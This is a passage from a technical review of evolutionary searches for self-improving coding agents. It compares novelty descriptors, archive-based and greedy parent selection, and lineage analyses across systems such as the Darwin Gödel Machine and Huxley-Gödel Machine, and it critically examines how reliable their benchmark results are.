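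These gains may not all come from measuring behavior, because the new version also starts from 100 programs grouped by behavior and sometimes shows programs from two different islands to the model. On one problem, results improved as the search mixed islands more often, up to half the time. Zhang and Lu did not try the same search with a measure that takes less compute than BehaveSim.

Nobody in this work applied BehaveSim to agents, though the state of the code after each edit could be treated as a partial solution. Another option is to record the agent's actions, such as opening a file or running a test. Either approach would handle both hard cases in principle, because a retry routine that never runs would not affect the record, and an agent that writes a test first would have a different record from one that writes three fixes.

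Zhang and Lu found that full execution traces, which record every change to a program's variables, did little better than the code itself because they contain so much irrelevant detail. An agent's log could have the same problem, since it may contain long file listings and error messages.

Differences in length would also distort the comparison. Suppose one agent takes 10 steps, another takes 40, and every state of one is 0.5 away from every state of the other. The total distance is at least 20, so BehaveSim's formula gives 1 − 20/10 = −1. Two 10-step agents with the same distance between states would score 0.5.

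Randomness is harder to deal with. Zhang and Lu suggest fixing the random seed or running an algorithm several times and comparing the distributions of its steps. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents vary from run to run even at temperature zero, so several runs are probably necessary, and each one costs money.

### Comparing solved tasks

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, use a descriptor that needs no extra tests. They represent each agent by a list with a 1 for every test task it solved and a 0 for every one it failed. They then compare lists by cosine distance. For lists of zeros and ones, this is

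distance(A, B) = 1 − (tasks both solved)/√(tasks A solved × tasks B solved)

If two agents each solve 25 tasks and have 20 in common, they are 1 − 20/25 = 0.2 apart. An agent's novelty is its mean distance to the four most similar agents in the archive. The search ranks agents by

score × √novelty

and makes the top two parents. The parents also share their logs and code changes, so each child can draw on the experience of both. Suppose the archive includes these four agents:

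| Agent | Score | Novelty | Score × √novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.158 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.179 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.155 |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

The search picks B and A, but C is nearly picked with less than half of A's score. Weng and colleagues describe novelty as a mild bias, and the square root does reduce its effect, but an agent with half the score of another still ranks higher if it is more than four times as novel.

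Agent D solved nothing, so it shares no solved tasks with any other agent. The formula therefore puts it at a distance of 1 from every other agent, even one that also solved nothing. (Weng and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This gives D the highest possible novelty, and in the ranking only its score of zero keeps it from becoming a parent. On SWE-bench, an earlier check also discards any agent that fails all of its first ten tasks.

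Measuring an agent's novelty as its mean distance to its four nearest neighbors in the archive penalizes copies, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's "novelty bonus". If those neighbors are each 0.2 away, adding an exact copy of the agent lowers its novelty from 0.20 to 0.15, and the copy also scores 0.15.

The ranking is deterministic, so if neither child works, the archive stays the same and the search picks the same two parents again.

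If agents are compared by which tasks they solve, two agents with different code but the same behavior count as alike, apart from the effects of noise. The measure only partly distinguishes agents that reach equal scores by different methods. They are far apart if the methods succeed on different tasks, but the distance is zero if they succeed on the same ones. Comparing final results similarly gave all of Zhang and Lu's sorting algorithms a similarity of 1. The measure also ignores how an agent failed. An agent that found the faulty line but wrote a bad fix gets the same 0 as one that never opened the right file, though the first may be a better stepping stone.

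### How noise creates novelty

Two runs of the same agent can look different by chance. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. It solves about 25 tasks in each run, but it solves only about 12.5 of the same tasks in both. If distance is one minus the share of solved tasks that the runs have in common, the runs are about 1 − 12.5/25 = 0.5 apart. Two different agents with nothing in common except this success rate would be just as far apart.

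Most agents are more consistent than that. Suppose an agent is certain to solve 20 tasks, has an even chance on 10 and cannot solve the other 20. It again solves about 25 per run, but two runs now have about 22.5 solved tasks in common, and the distance between them is about 0.1. Two perfectly consistent agents that each solve 25 tasks and disagree on about five would be the same distance apart.

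The example is realistic in treating 20% of the tasks as unstable. The run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured corresponds to between 10% and 65% of tasks being unstable, if an agent has an even chance of solving each unstable task and the results are independent.

Noise raises the measured novelty of inconsistent agents more than that of consistent ones. A consistent agent with four exact copies in the archive has a novelty of zero, so the search will not choose it. The inconsistent agent in the example would still have a novelty of about 0.1 with four copies, because each copy would solve a slightly different set of tasks. When two agents have the same average score, the rule can therefore favor the less reliable one.

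Weak agents also tend to look more novel than strong ones. Two runs of an agent with a 20% chance of solving each task are about 0.8 apart, compared with 0.2 for an agent with an 80% chance. Multiplying novelty by the score offsets this, but the novelty value still partly reflects an agent's weakness.

A single distance between two agents is less reliable when the test has few tasks. Weng and colleagues ran their Polyglot search on only ten. If an agent solves four of them in one run and only three of those four in a second, the cosine distance between its two sets of results is 0.13.

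Running every task twice and recording the share of successes instead of a 0 or 1 would help by reducing the distance of 0.1 in the example to about 0.05, but it would double the cost. Weng and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $120 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $370 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A language model's judgment

A language model can judge differences that are hard to express as a formula. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used one to place texts in a MAP-Elites grid. For opinions about eating vegetables, they asked the model whether a text was positive or negative and used the probabilities of the two answers to position the text. For short stories about a spy and a politician, they asked about genre and whether the ending was happy or tragic.

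Equal changes in these probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in meaning, so Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower toward the ends of the scale. Their search filled more of the grid with good texts than searches that didn't look for variety. They used the same kind of model judgment to guide the search and to score the results, which could have made the results look better than they were. So they also had people rate a selection of the texts, and found that people and the model agreed reasonably well.

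A model could read an agent's log in the same way and answer questions such as whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing. This might handle both hard cases, but someone would still have to choose the questions. The model's answers would also need to be checked against human judgments of agent logs, because these logs are much longer than the texts in these experiments. The novelty checks in Meta Agent Search and ShinkaEvolve don't use logs, because they run before the search has tested the design.

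### Variety from several models

Another approach is to have different language models write the changes. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tried this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another in a simulated computer memory. Their descriptors, which come mainly from running the program, are the share of memory it touches and its length multiplied by how long it survives.

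Donaghy and Rastogi compared a search using one model to groups of four searches that exchanged their best programs. Some groups used four copies of the same model, and others used four different models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Every setup made about the same total number of model calls.

| Arrangement | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
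| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

Judging by coverage, the extra variety seems to have come from the different models, since four searches with the same model covered no more than one search. The QD-scores are less certain, because a figure caption in the same paper gives the highest final value to the single-model groups. The effect on the best program is also unclear. In the mixed group, Claude Sonnet 4.6's best programs beat or tied 85.0% of a set of human-written opponents, compared with 82.5% in a group of its own copies, with standard deviations of about 9 and 11 points.

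Researchers could easily rotate the model that edits the agents in a search, but they would need a behavior descriptor to tell whether the agents had become more varied in behavior or only in coding style.

### What makes a descriptor useful

A good descriptor has to be repeatable. Researchers can check this by testing some agents twice and comparing the distance between an agent's two runs with its distance from other agents. Weng and colleagues' task lists could fail this check when the archive holds many similar agents, because noise may account for most of the distance between them.

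The descriptor also has to require little compute, since testing already uses more than any other part of an agent search. Comparing code takes little compute, and comparing solved tasks takes almost none beyond what scoring already uses. Comparing steps requires storing and processing logs, and probably running each agent several times.

A measure of behavioral diversity should also be hard to satisfy trivially. An agent can change its code or its number of model calls without gaining any ability, much as Lehman and Stanley's robots could reach new positions by wandering outside the maze. Solving a new task is harder to fake, but which tasks an agent solves can still vary by luck. *Habitats* (2026), a system that evolves reward functions for reinforcement learning, also measures diversity by differences in performance. Its instructions to the model that plans each generation describe a population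 with high diversity and low quality as "in chaos".

Most importantly, a descriptor should help predict which agents will have useful descendants. A descriptor can capture real differences and still guide a search poorly. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) compared descriptors written by experts with sets of descriptors written by a language model on four simulated tasks, such as grasping a mug. The experts' descriptors measured meaningful differences, such as where the gripper first touched the mug, but searches that used them found fewer successful movements in 50 generations than searches that used the language model's.

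Garrabé and colleagues explain this by distinguishing descriptors that capture useful variety from ones that steer a search toward early successes. They expect the experts' descriptors to produce more useful variety in longer runs. Agent searches are usually short, so they may need the second kind. The comparison is confounded, though, because the language model also wrote the score that guided its searches, and those searches used several grids at once.

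An agent's benchmark score alone apparently does not reliably predict its potential for further improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys work that found a mismatch between the two. The method it describes therefore measures the performance of an agent's whole clade, so it has to wait for descendants instead of predicting their performance from the agent's behavior.

Nobody appears to have shown that any descriptor predicts which agents will have useful descendants. Zhang and Lu's results come closest, but they concern algorithms and whole searches, not the descendants of particular programs. Weng and colleagues' system scored higher than a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it used both a novelty term and experience shared between agents, and they did not test it without the novelty term.

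The archive from the runs would not show whether novelty itself leads to better descendants, because novel agents became parents more often and so had more chances to produce good ones. A fairer test would pair agents with similar scores but different novelty, give each the same number of children and later generations, and compare their best descendants.

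## Whether archives produce better agents

An archive clearly helps a search that otherwise couldn't undo a bad change. It is less clear that an archive does better than always building on the best agent so far. The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared the Darwin Gödel Machine with weaker versions of itself on both coding benchmarks.

| Version | Next parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
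|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | none | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest agent only | the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy | the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | any agent, favoring high scores and few children | 50.0% | 38.0% |

### What each comparison isolates

The latest-only version keeps harmful changes as well as helpful ones. If half of all working changes add three points and half subtract three, a search that accepts them all will on average end where it began, while one that keeps only the improvements will gain an average of three points for every two changes. The latest-only version gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, roughly as expected from a search that cannot return to an earlier agent.

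The greedy version is the fairer test of stepping stones because it can return to an earlier agent and differs from the full system only in how it chooses parents. It recovers 16.7 of the 27 points between the latest-only version and the full system on SWE-bench, and 16 of the 24 points on Polyglot. Around two-thirds of the archive's apparent benefit therefore comes from being able to return to the best agent, which requires only one saved copy. Stepping stones could explain at most the remaining 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

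Zhang and colleagues attribute this remainder to letting every agent serve as a potential stepping stone. But the full system could also have done better because it spread risk or coped better with noisy scores. On SWE-bench, the staged tests never recheck an agent that solves 40% or less of the first 60 tasks, so a greedy search below that level can keep building on an agent that scored well by luck. Regularly retesting the parent might remove much of the difference.

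### How large the gap to greedy search is

On Polyglot, the full system's best agent solved 19 of 50 tasks and the greedy version's best agent solved 15. Even if both agents attempted the same tasks and their results are moderately correlated, the standard error of the difference is 6 to 7 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is not statistically significant.

Repeated runs make the gap between the full system and the greedy version look more reliable. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and report a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On 50 tasks, only scores of 38%, 42% and 42% fit those figures. If the greedy version ran once and its scores vary as much between runs, a result as low as 30% has a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. This calculation estimates the spread from only three runs, all on the same 50 tasks.

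The scores are also inflated, because each is the best of many agents on the tasks that guided the search. When Zhang and colleagues tested the full system's best agent on all 225 Polyglot tasks, its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%. The full set is not noticeably harder, since the starting agent scored 14.2% on it and 14.0% on the 50 tasks. The drop is almost as large as the best agent's lead over the greedy version. They report no score on the full set for the greedy version's agent, so its drop could be smaller or larger.

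The larger SWE-bench gap is hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues don't say how many times they ran the greedy version or on which tasks. A score of 39.7% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200. It could be 23 out of 58, if two tasks failed to run, or the average of three tests on 200 tasks. Assuming the same moderate correlation, the gap would be about three standard errors with 200 tasks, but only 1.6 with about 60. Neither estimate accounts for how the result might change if the search were repeated.

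The budgets were also unequal. A run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the latest-only version or the one in which the starting agent makes all the changes. This is probably partly because more of the full system's agents worked (51.3%, against 32.5% for each of the others) and went on to the expensive tests. Better agents also tend to cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues argue that a costlier method that keeps improving is preferable to one that stalls. That is reasonable when the comparison is with the latest-only version, which hardly improved. But they report neither the cost nor the progress of the greedy version, so it might have kept improving with more turns.

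### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding. Each agent's program contains the part that does the task and the part that writes improvements, and the agent can rewrite either. Each search ran for 100 turns on both predicting whether a conference had accepted a machine-learning paper and writing reward functions, the scores from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The best agents from each search were then tested on held-out tasks. The table gives the median of five runs for each version, with 95% intervals in brackets.

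| Task | Starting agent | Latest agent only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

Repeated runs and held-out tasks make this stronger evidence than the original ablations. The intervals don't overlap on either task, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report p < 0.05 for both. (With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, so they presumably used a one-sided test or an approximation.)

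But the comparison is again with a latest-only search, which cannot return to an earlier agent, and the scoring makes this a greater handicap. The starting agent gets zero on paper review because its answers are in the wrong format, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right. Much of the difference may therefore depend on whether a search found a working format and kept it. An agent that fails the early test on either task also gets zero for all the remaining tasks on both, so one bad change to the code for robot rewards can erase the gains in paper review.

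The main experiments in Hyperagents don't include a greedy version or an archive ablation for coding, but they show how much coding results can vary between searches. Over five runs with the Darwin Gödel Machine's settings, the full Hyperagents system reached a median of 34% on the 50 Polyglot tasks, with an interval of 30% to 38%. The greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 30%, the bottom of that interval. The two systems differ, but this suggests that a single low score is weak evidence about a search method.

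### Information from other agents

In Hyperagents, the part that writes improvements can also read earlier agents and their test results. Removing the archive may therefore take away this information as well as the parents for new agents, and access to the information might explain some of an archive's value.

Weng and colleagues argue that ordinary archives waste most of their variety because a discovery in one family of agents never reaches the others. They compared Group-Evolving Agents, in which pairs of parents share their records, with their own implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each parent uses only its own records. Each method produced 60 agents on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot, using the same sequence of models. The two methods cost about the same, roughly $13,000 per run on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

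Group-Evolving Agents scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Weng and colleagues also traced nine useful changes to the agents' tools on SWE-bench. Their best agent had eight of them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. The Darwin Gödel Machine had also discovered the other four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. If sharing between branches brought these changes together in Group-Evolving Agents, an archive can hold useful changes that a search without sharing does not combine.

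The best agent also drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the competing agent. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because when every child learns from two parents, the number of ancestors can grow about twice as fast as with one, whether or not the second parent contributed anything useful.

The headline SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks and 71.0% matches 355 out of 500, but neither score is possible with the other number of tasks. The third-best agents are easier to compare because their scores, 63.3% and 48.3%, are both possible with 60 tasks. They would then differ by nine tasks, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain all of the advantage. But Weng and colleagues report no repeated searches, and their novelty-based parent rule may account for part of the advantage.

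Weng and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of sharing. They put bugs into agents and counted the turns needed to repair them. An agent that could see the record of a related agent that worked needed 1.4 turns on average over five trials, and an agent on its own needed 5. But a record of similar code without the bug nearly contains the fix, so the experiment doesn't show how much sharing helps an agent find something new.

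*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of information more directly. Its system chooses parents in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine and adds two kinds of edit. An agent can still learn from the log of one failed task, but it can also compare its own logs from two tasks, or compare its log with the log of an agent from another lineage on the same task. It never copies the other agent's code.

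A simple model shows why this might help. Suppose a task depends on five parts of the scaffold and one of them is faulty. After a single failure, the agent can't tell which part is at fault, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. If another agent's success rules out three of the parts, a guess between the remaining two is right 50% of the time. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, better guesses sped up the search. But the simulations assume that comparing logs improves the guesses, so only experiments with real agents can show whether it does.

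Those experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, and allowed each search 200 task attempts. On 60 Polyglot tasks the results were:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (neither comparison) | 77.9% |
| Without logs from other lineages | 74.6% |
| Without comparing its own logs | 79.7% |
| Full Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% |

Removing the logs from other lineages lowered the score by 18.6 points, which is the best evidence so far that agents benefit from information about other designs. The full system's advantage also carried over to new benchmarks, which would not happen if it came from lucky scores on the Polyglot tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent the full system developed on Polyglot scored 26.7%, compared with 13.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent and 16.7% for the starting agent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the three agents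 scored 55.0%, 43.3% and 41.7%, respectively.

In the ablation, the version without logs from other lineages scored below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, although it has an extra kind of edit. The difference is only about two tasks, so it may be noise. When the search ran on SWE-bench Verified, the full system led by three tasks in 60, with 78.3% against 73.3%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent searches they could run.

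These results support letting agents read the archive, but don't show that the archive needs to contain weak designs. The useful logs could have come from a few strong agents in different lineages. All the versions chose parents from an archive, so the experiment can't show how a greedy search with the same information would have performed.

### High scores that disappear on retesting

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) provides another rough comparison between greedy search and an archive. It reports results for the Darwin Gödel Machine and for SICA, the earlier self-improving agent whose approach Zhang and colleagues copied in their greedy version. With Qwen3-Coder-30B as the coding model, SICA reached 25.1% on all 225 Polyglot tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1%, both from a base of 20.0%. The two systems differ in more than how they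 choose parents. The two-point gap is also well within sampling error, and much smaller than the 8-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found on 50 tasks.

Fu and colleagues' own system, SIFT, uses a language model as a judge to compare pairs of agents' code and pick the better agent. It combines these judgments into a ranking, then chooses parents based on their rank, their test scores and how often they have already been parents. With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT scored 35.1% on Polyglot with the judge and 29.8% without it. Three more runs with the judge scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, so the judge probably helps.

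In one search, the judge ranked an agent first even though others had higher test scores. SIFT used it as a parent, and its child became the best agent of the search, solving 42% of the 50 tasks. A greedy search would have passed over the parent, so this could be a stepping-stone effect. However, Fu and colleagues did not run a greedy search from the same point for comparison. The parent's low score may also have been bad luck, in which case the judge only corrected a measurement error.

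Fu and colleagues also tried SIFT on TerminalBench, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. The search used 50 of the tasks, and they later tested selected agents three times on all 89.

| Agent | Score during search | Average when retested |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest scorer, search with judge | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Highest scorer, search without judge | 19 of 50 | 29.2% |
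| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

Both top scorers appeared to improve by 10 points, but both fell back to about the starting level when retested. In the search with the judge, the top scorer's main addition was a routine for checking answers, but it was switched off by default, which the judge identified from the code. A comparison based on the highest score in each search would have shown a gain where there was none, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive ablations rely on comparisons of this kind.

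*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a search finds good designs separately from how well it selects them. Its agents write programs that train image classifiers when only a few images have labels. For each search, the paper records the true performance of the best program found and of the program that a given selection method would choose. The best programs beat the strongest human-designed methods in 8 of 12 settings, but choosing by the search's own feedback reduced performance by as much as 47%. An archive can therefore contain a much better design than the one the search selects. Comparisons of search methods should report both figures, since a method could be better at finding good designs but worse at selecting them.

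### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare three rules for choosing a parent: always use the best agent, choose among the best five, or choose from the whole archive. All three searches could return to earlier agents and would regularly retest their leading agents. Each rule would run with and without logs from other agents, making six versions. All six would have the same starting agent, models and dollar budget, including the cost of tests.

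Polyglot's 225 tasks could be divided into 60 for the search, 60 for choosing the final agent and 105 for the reported score. Every version would also need many independent runs. If repeated searches vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, each version needs about 11 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. The possible results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
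|---|---|
| All three parent rules do equally well | the archive's earlier advantage came from noise or unequal budgets |
| The best five match the whole archive, and both beat the single best | spreading risk |
| The whole archive beats the best five | stepping stones |
| Logs from other agents help under every parent rule | information |

These 66 runs would cost about $1.5 million if each cost as much as a Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench. Fu and colleagues paid about $34 in model fees for a 30-turn search on Polyglot with Qwen3-Coder-30B. At that price, 66 runs would cost about $2,300 before the extra tests. Thirty turns may be too few for a weak design to lead to a strong one, but even 66 runs five times as long would together cost less than one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench.

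## What the family trees of agents show

Researchers can study the record of a finished search without doing new runs. If the search stored each agent's parent, they can use lineage analysis, which traces the winning agent back through its ancestors to the starting agent. This can show that the search built on weak or long-neglected agents, but it can't show that the search needed those agents to succeed.

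### How to measure a lineage

Suppose a search makes seven children from one starting agent, in this order:

| Agent | Parent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 26% |
| 2 | 0 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 5 | 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 6 | 38% |

Agent 7 wins, and its lineage is 0, 2, 6, 7. Researchers can measure four things about it:

- Depth is the number of edits between the starting agent and the winner, here three.
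- A dip is a step where the child scores below its parent. This lineage has one, from 20% to 18%.
- Delay is how long a design waits before the search builds on it. Agent 2 waited four turns.
- The contributing share is the part of the archive that lies on the lineage, here four of eight agents, or half.

The delay is good evidence that the search used its archive, because a search that kept only the three newest agents would have lost agent 2. A greedy search would also have ignored agent 2 and built on agent 4, which scored 28% at the time. But building on agent 4 might also have led to an agent that scored 38%. The search didn't try this, so the record can't show whether it would have worked.

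The contributing share can be too low because it leaves out agents that helped only by appearing in a prompt. It also tends to rise when each child has two parents, as in Group-Evolving Agents.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's tree

Zhang and colleagues drew the family tree of the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run on SWE-bench. Twice in the best agent's lineage, at iterations 4 and 56, an agent scored lower than its parent, but the search built on it and later produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. The tree also shows many descendants of agent 24, an agent they describe as a key innovation. They take both patterns as evidence that open-ended search is better than always building on the best agent.

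The dips in score show that the search was not greedy. Each low-scoring agent had a higher-scoring parent in the archive, so a greedy search would not have built on it. But every winning agent has ancestors, and weak ones among them show a stepping-stone effect only if a greedy search would have missed the gain.

The dips may be noise rather than real losses of ability. Suppose a parent and child are equally able and each solves about 40% of tasks. If both are tested on the same 60 tasks and their results are moderately correlated, the child will score lower about 45% of the time and tie about 10% of the time. Even a lineage whose real ability rises by three points with each of ten edits, from 20% to 50%, will have two or three dips in its score on average.

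The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents makes drops in score from parent to child more likely, because it favors high scores and some of those are due to luck. If run-to-run luck put a parent's score one standard deviation above its true rate, an equally good child would score lower nearly 80% of the time.

Agent 24's many descendants are also weak evidence that the archive helps. Large families can arise by chance. If a search picked parents uniformly at random and kept every child, the first child and its descendants would make up half of the archive on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine also favors high scorers, so a strong agent will tend to have many descendants. If agent 24 had the best score when it appeared, a greedy search would have built on it too.

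### Whether scores predict descendants

Family trees can also show how well an agent's score predicts the success of its descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compared each agent's score with the best score among its descendants in finished runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

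Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark performance and the potential for further improvement often diverge. Some weak agents being valuable stepping stones could explain this, but noise in the scores also lowers the correlation. Suppose the agents' true abilities and the noise in their scores each have a standard deviation of 4 points. Even if true ability perfectly predicted the performance of an agent's best descendant, the correlation between the agent's measured score and that performance would be only 0.71.

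The best descendant's score also depends on how many descendants an agent has, since each one is another chance of a good or lucky score. All the ancestors of the best agent in a tree have the same best descendant, so these agents are not independent data points.

### The clade measure

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, Wang and colleagues' own system, judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Ideally it would use the clade's metaproductivity:

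CMP(a) = the expected score of the best agent in a's clade when the search ends

Nobody can know this value during a search, so the system estimates it from the tests run so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved in a's clade/all tasks attempted in a's clade

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solved 4 and 5 of 20. Agent B solved 8 of 20 and its two children solved 11 and 13. A has the higher score, but its clade (the agent and its descendants) solved 21 of 60 tasks (35%), while B's clade solved 32 of 60 (53%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to build on B.

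It doesn't always choose the agent with the highest estimate. Instead it uses Thompson sampling, which gives uncertain options a chance:

1. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the numbers of successes and failures in the agent's clade.
2. It makes the agent with the highest number the next parent.

The more tests a clade has, the narrower its distribution. In the experiments, τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and rises, which narrows all the distributions. At the start, the number drawn for a new agent that failed its only test would still be higher than B's about 22% of the time. With a tenth of the budget left, this would fall to about 1%.

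The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing agents from creating them. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on a whole set of tasks, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one task at a time and uses the same kind of sampling to choose which agent to test, based on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests it would have about 55 agents, with 15 tests each on average. If each agent were tested on 60 tasks, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

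Wang and colleagues compared how well the measure each system uses to choose parents predicted an agent's best descendant. They left the agent's own tests and the entire branch containing its best descendant out of the clade estimate, so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. The weighted correlations give more influence to agents whose estimates rest on more tests.

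| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade measure did best in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench is small when all agents count equally. Each system's figures come from its own tree, so differences between the trees may also affect the comparison.

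These correlations show that when some branches from an agent do well, its other branches tend to do well too. One explanation is that the agent has a potential its own score doesn't capture. Another is that the agent is better or worse than its few tests suggested, and its descendants' tests correct the error. Wang and colleagues list more reliable estimates as an advantage of pooling results. To separate the explanations, researchers could test each agent many more times and check whether its clade's results still predict anything that its own score does not.

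The measure also cannot identify a stepping stone before the search has used it. An agent without children is the only member of its clade, so a weak one gets a low estimate until its descendants do well. And because the estimate is an average, it can stay low when an agent has one excellent descendant and many poor ones. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing the more successful agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

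### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

In the main comparison, all three systems started from the same agent and could run up to 800 task tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks, while two Qwen models filled these roles on Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
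| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and, judging by the percentages, two out of 59 on Polyglot. Both leads are well within sampling error. The reduction in computing time is much larger, but at least part of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel without making them wait for each other, which a search could do without the clade measure.

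Fu and colleagues also point out that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents on randomly chosen tasks, so an agent can score well because it got easy ones. With 15 tests, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Pooling results across a clade helps agents with many descendants, but not new ones. Fu and colleagues therefore test every agent in their own system on the same tasks.

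A longer search used 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. On the 207 Lite tasks that the search had not used, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent running on the same model. So some of the improvement seems to carry over to new tasks, although the agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent.

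### The Gödel machine theorem

The system takes part of its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors, described in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected utility. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could imitate a Gödel machine under these assumptions:

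- Only the final agent's performance matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- Proofs use none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

In this setting tests don't use up the budget, whereas in the experiments the budget is a number of tests. More importantly, the theorem concerns the true CMP and doesn't limit how much worse the search can do when it relies on an estimate. The theorem is therefore a reason to try to estimate the clade's potential, but it doesn't show that the Huxley-Gödel Machine performs close to optimally.

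The theorem also doesn't show that a search needs an archive. The Gödel machine in the proof considers one parent and one child at a time, and accepts or rejects the child. A search that could measure each agent's potential exactly would need only a single current agent. Real searches may need archives because their estimates of which agents will lead to better ones are so uncertain.

### The ancestry of evolved programs

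*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more family trees. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 searches run with four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each search ran for 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 programs for six mathematical problems, such as packing circles, and ten programming-contest problems. Each evolved program is a solution to a single problem, not an agent, and the system that writes it stays the same.

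The lineages were short. The best program had a median depth of 6 for mathematics and 4 for the contests, so most of the roughly 100 programs in a search were not its ancestors. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that these searches spent most of their budget on dead branches. However, some of those programs may have helped by appearing in prompts, and short lineages are normal in a branching search. The best mathematical program typically appeared at about iteration 75, and a program found then would have an average depth of about 4.9 if parents were picked uniformly at random from all earlier programs.

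Only four to six edits separate the first program from the best one, so there is little room for several weak designs in a row to serve as stepping stones.

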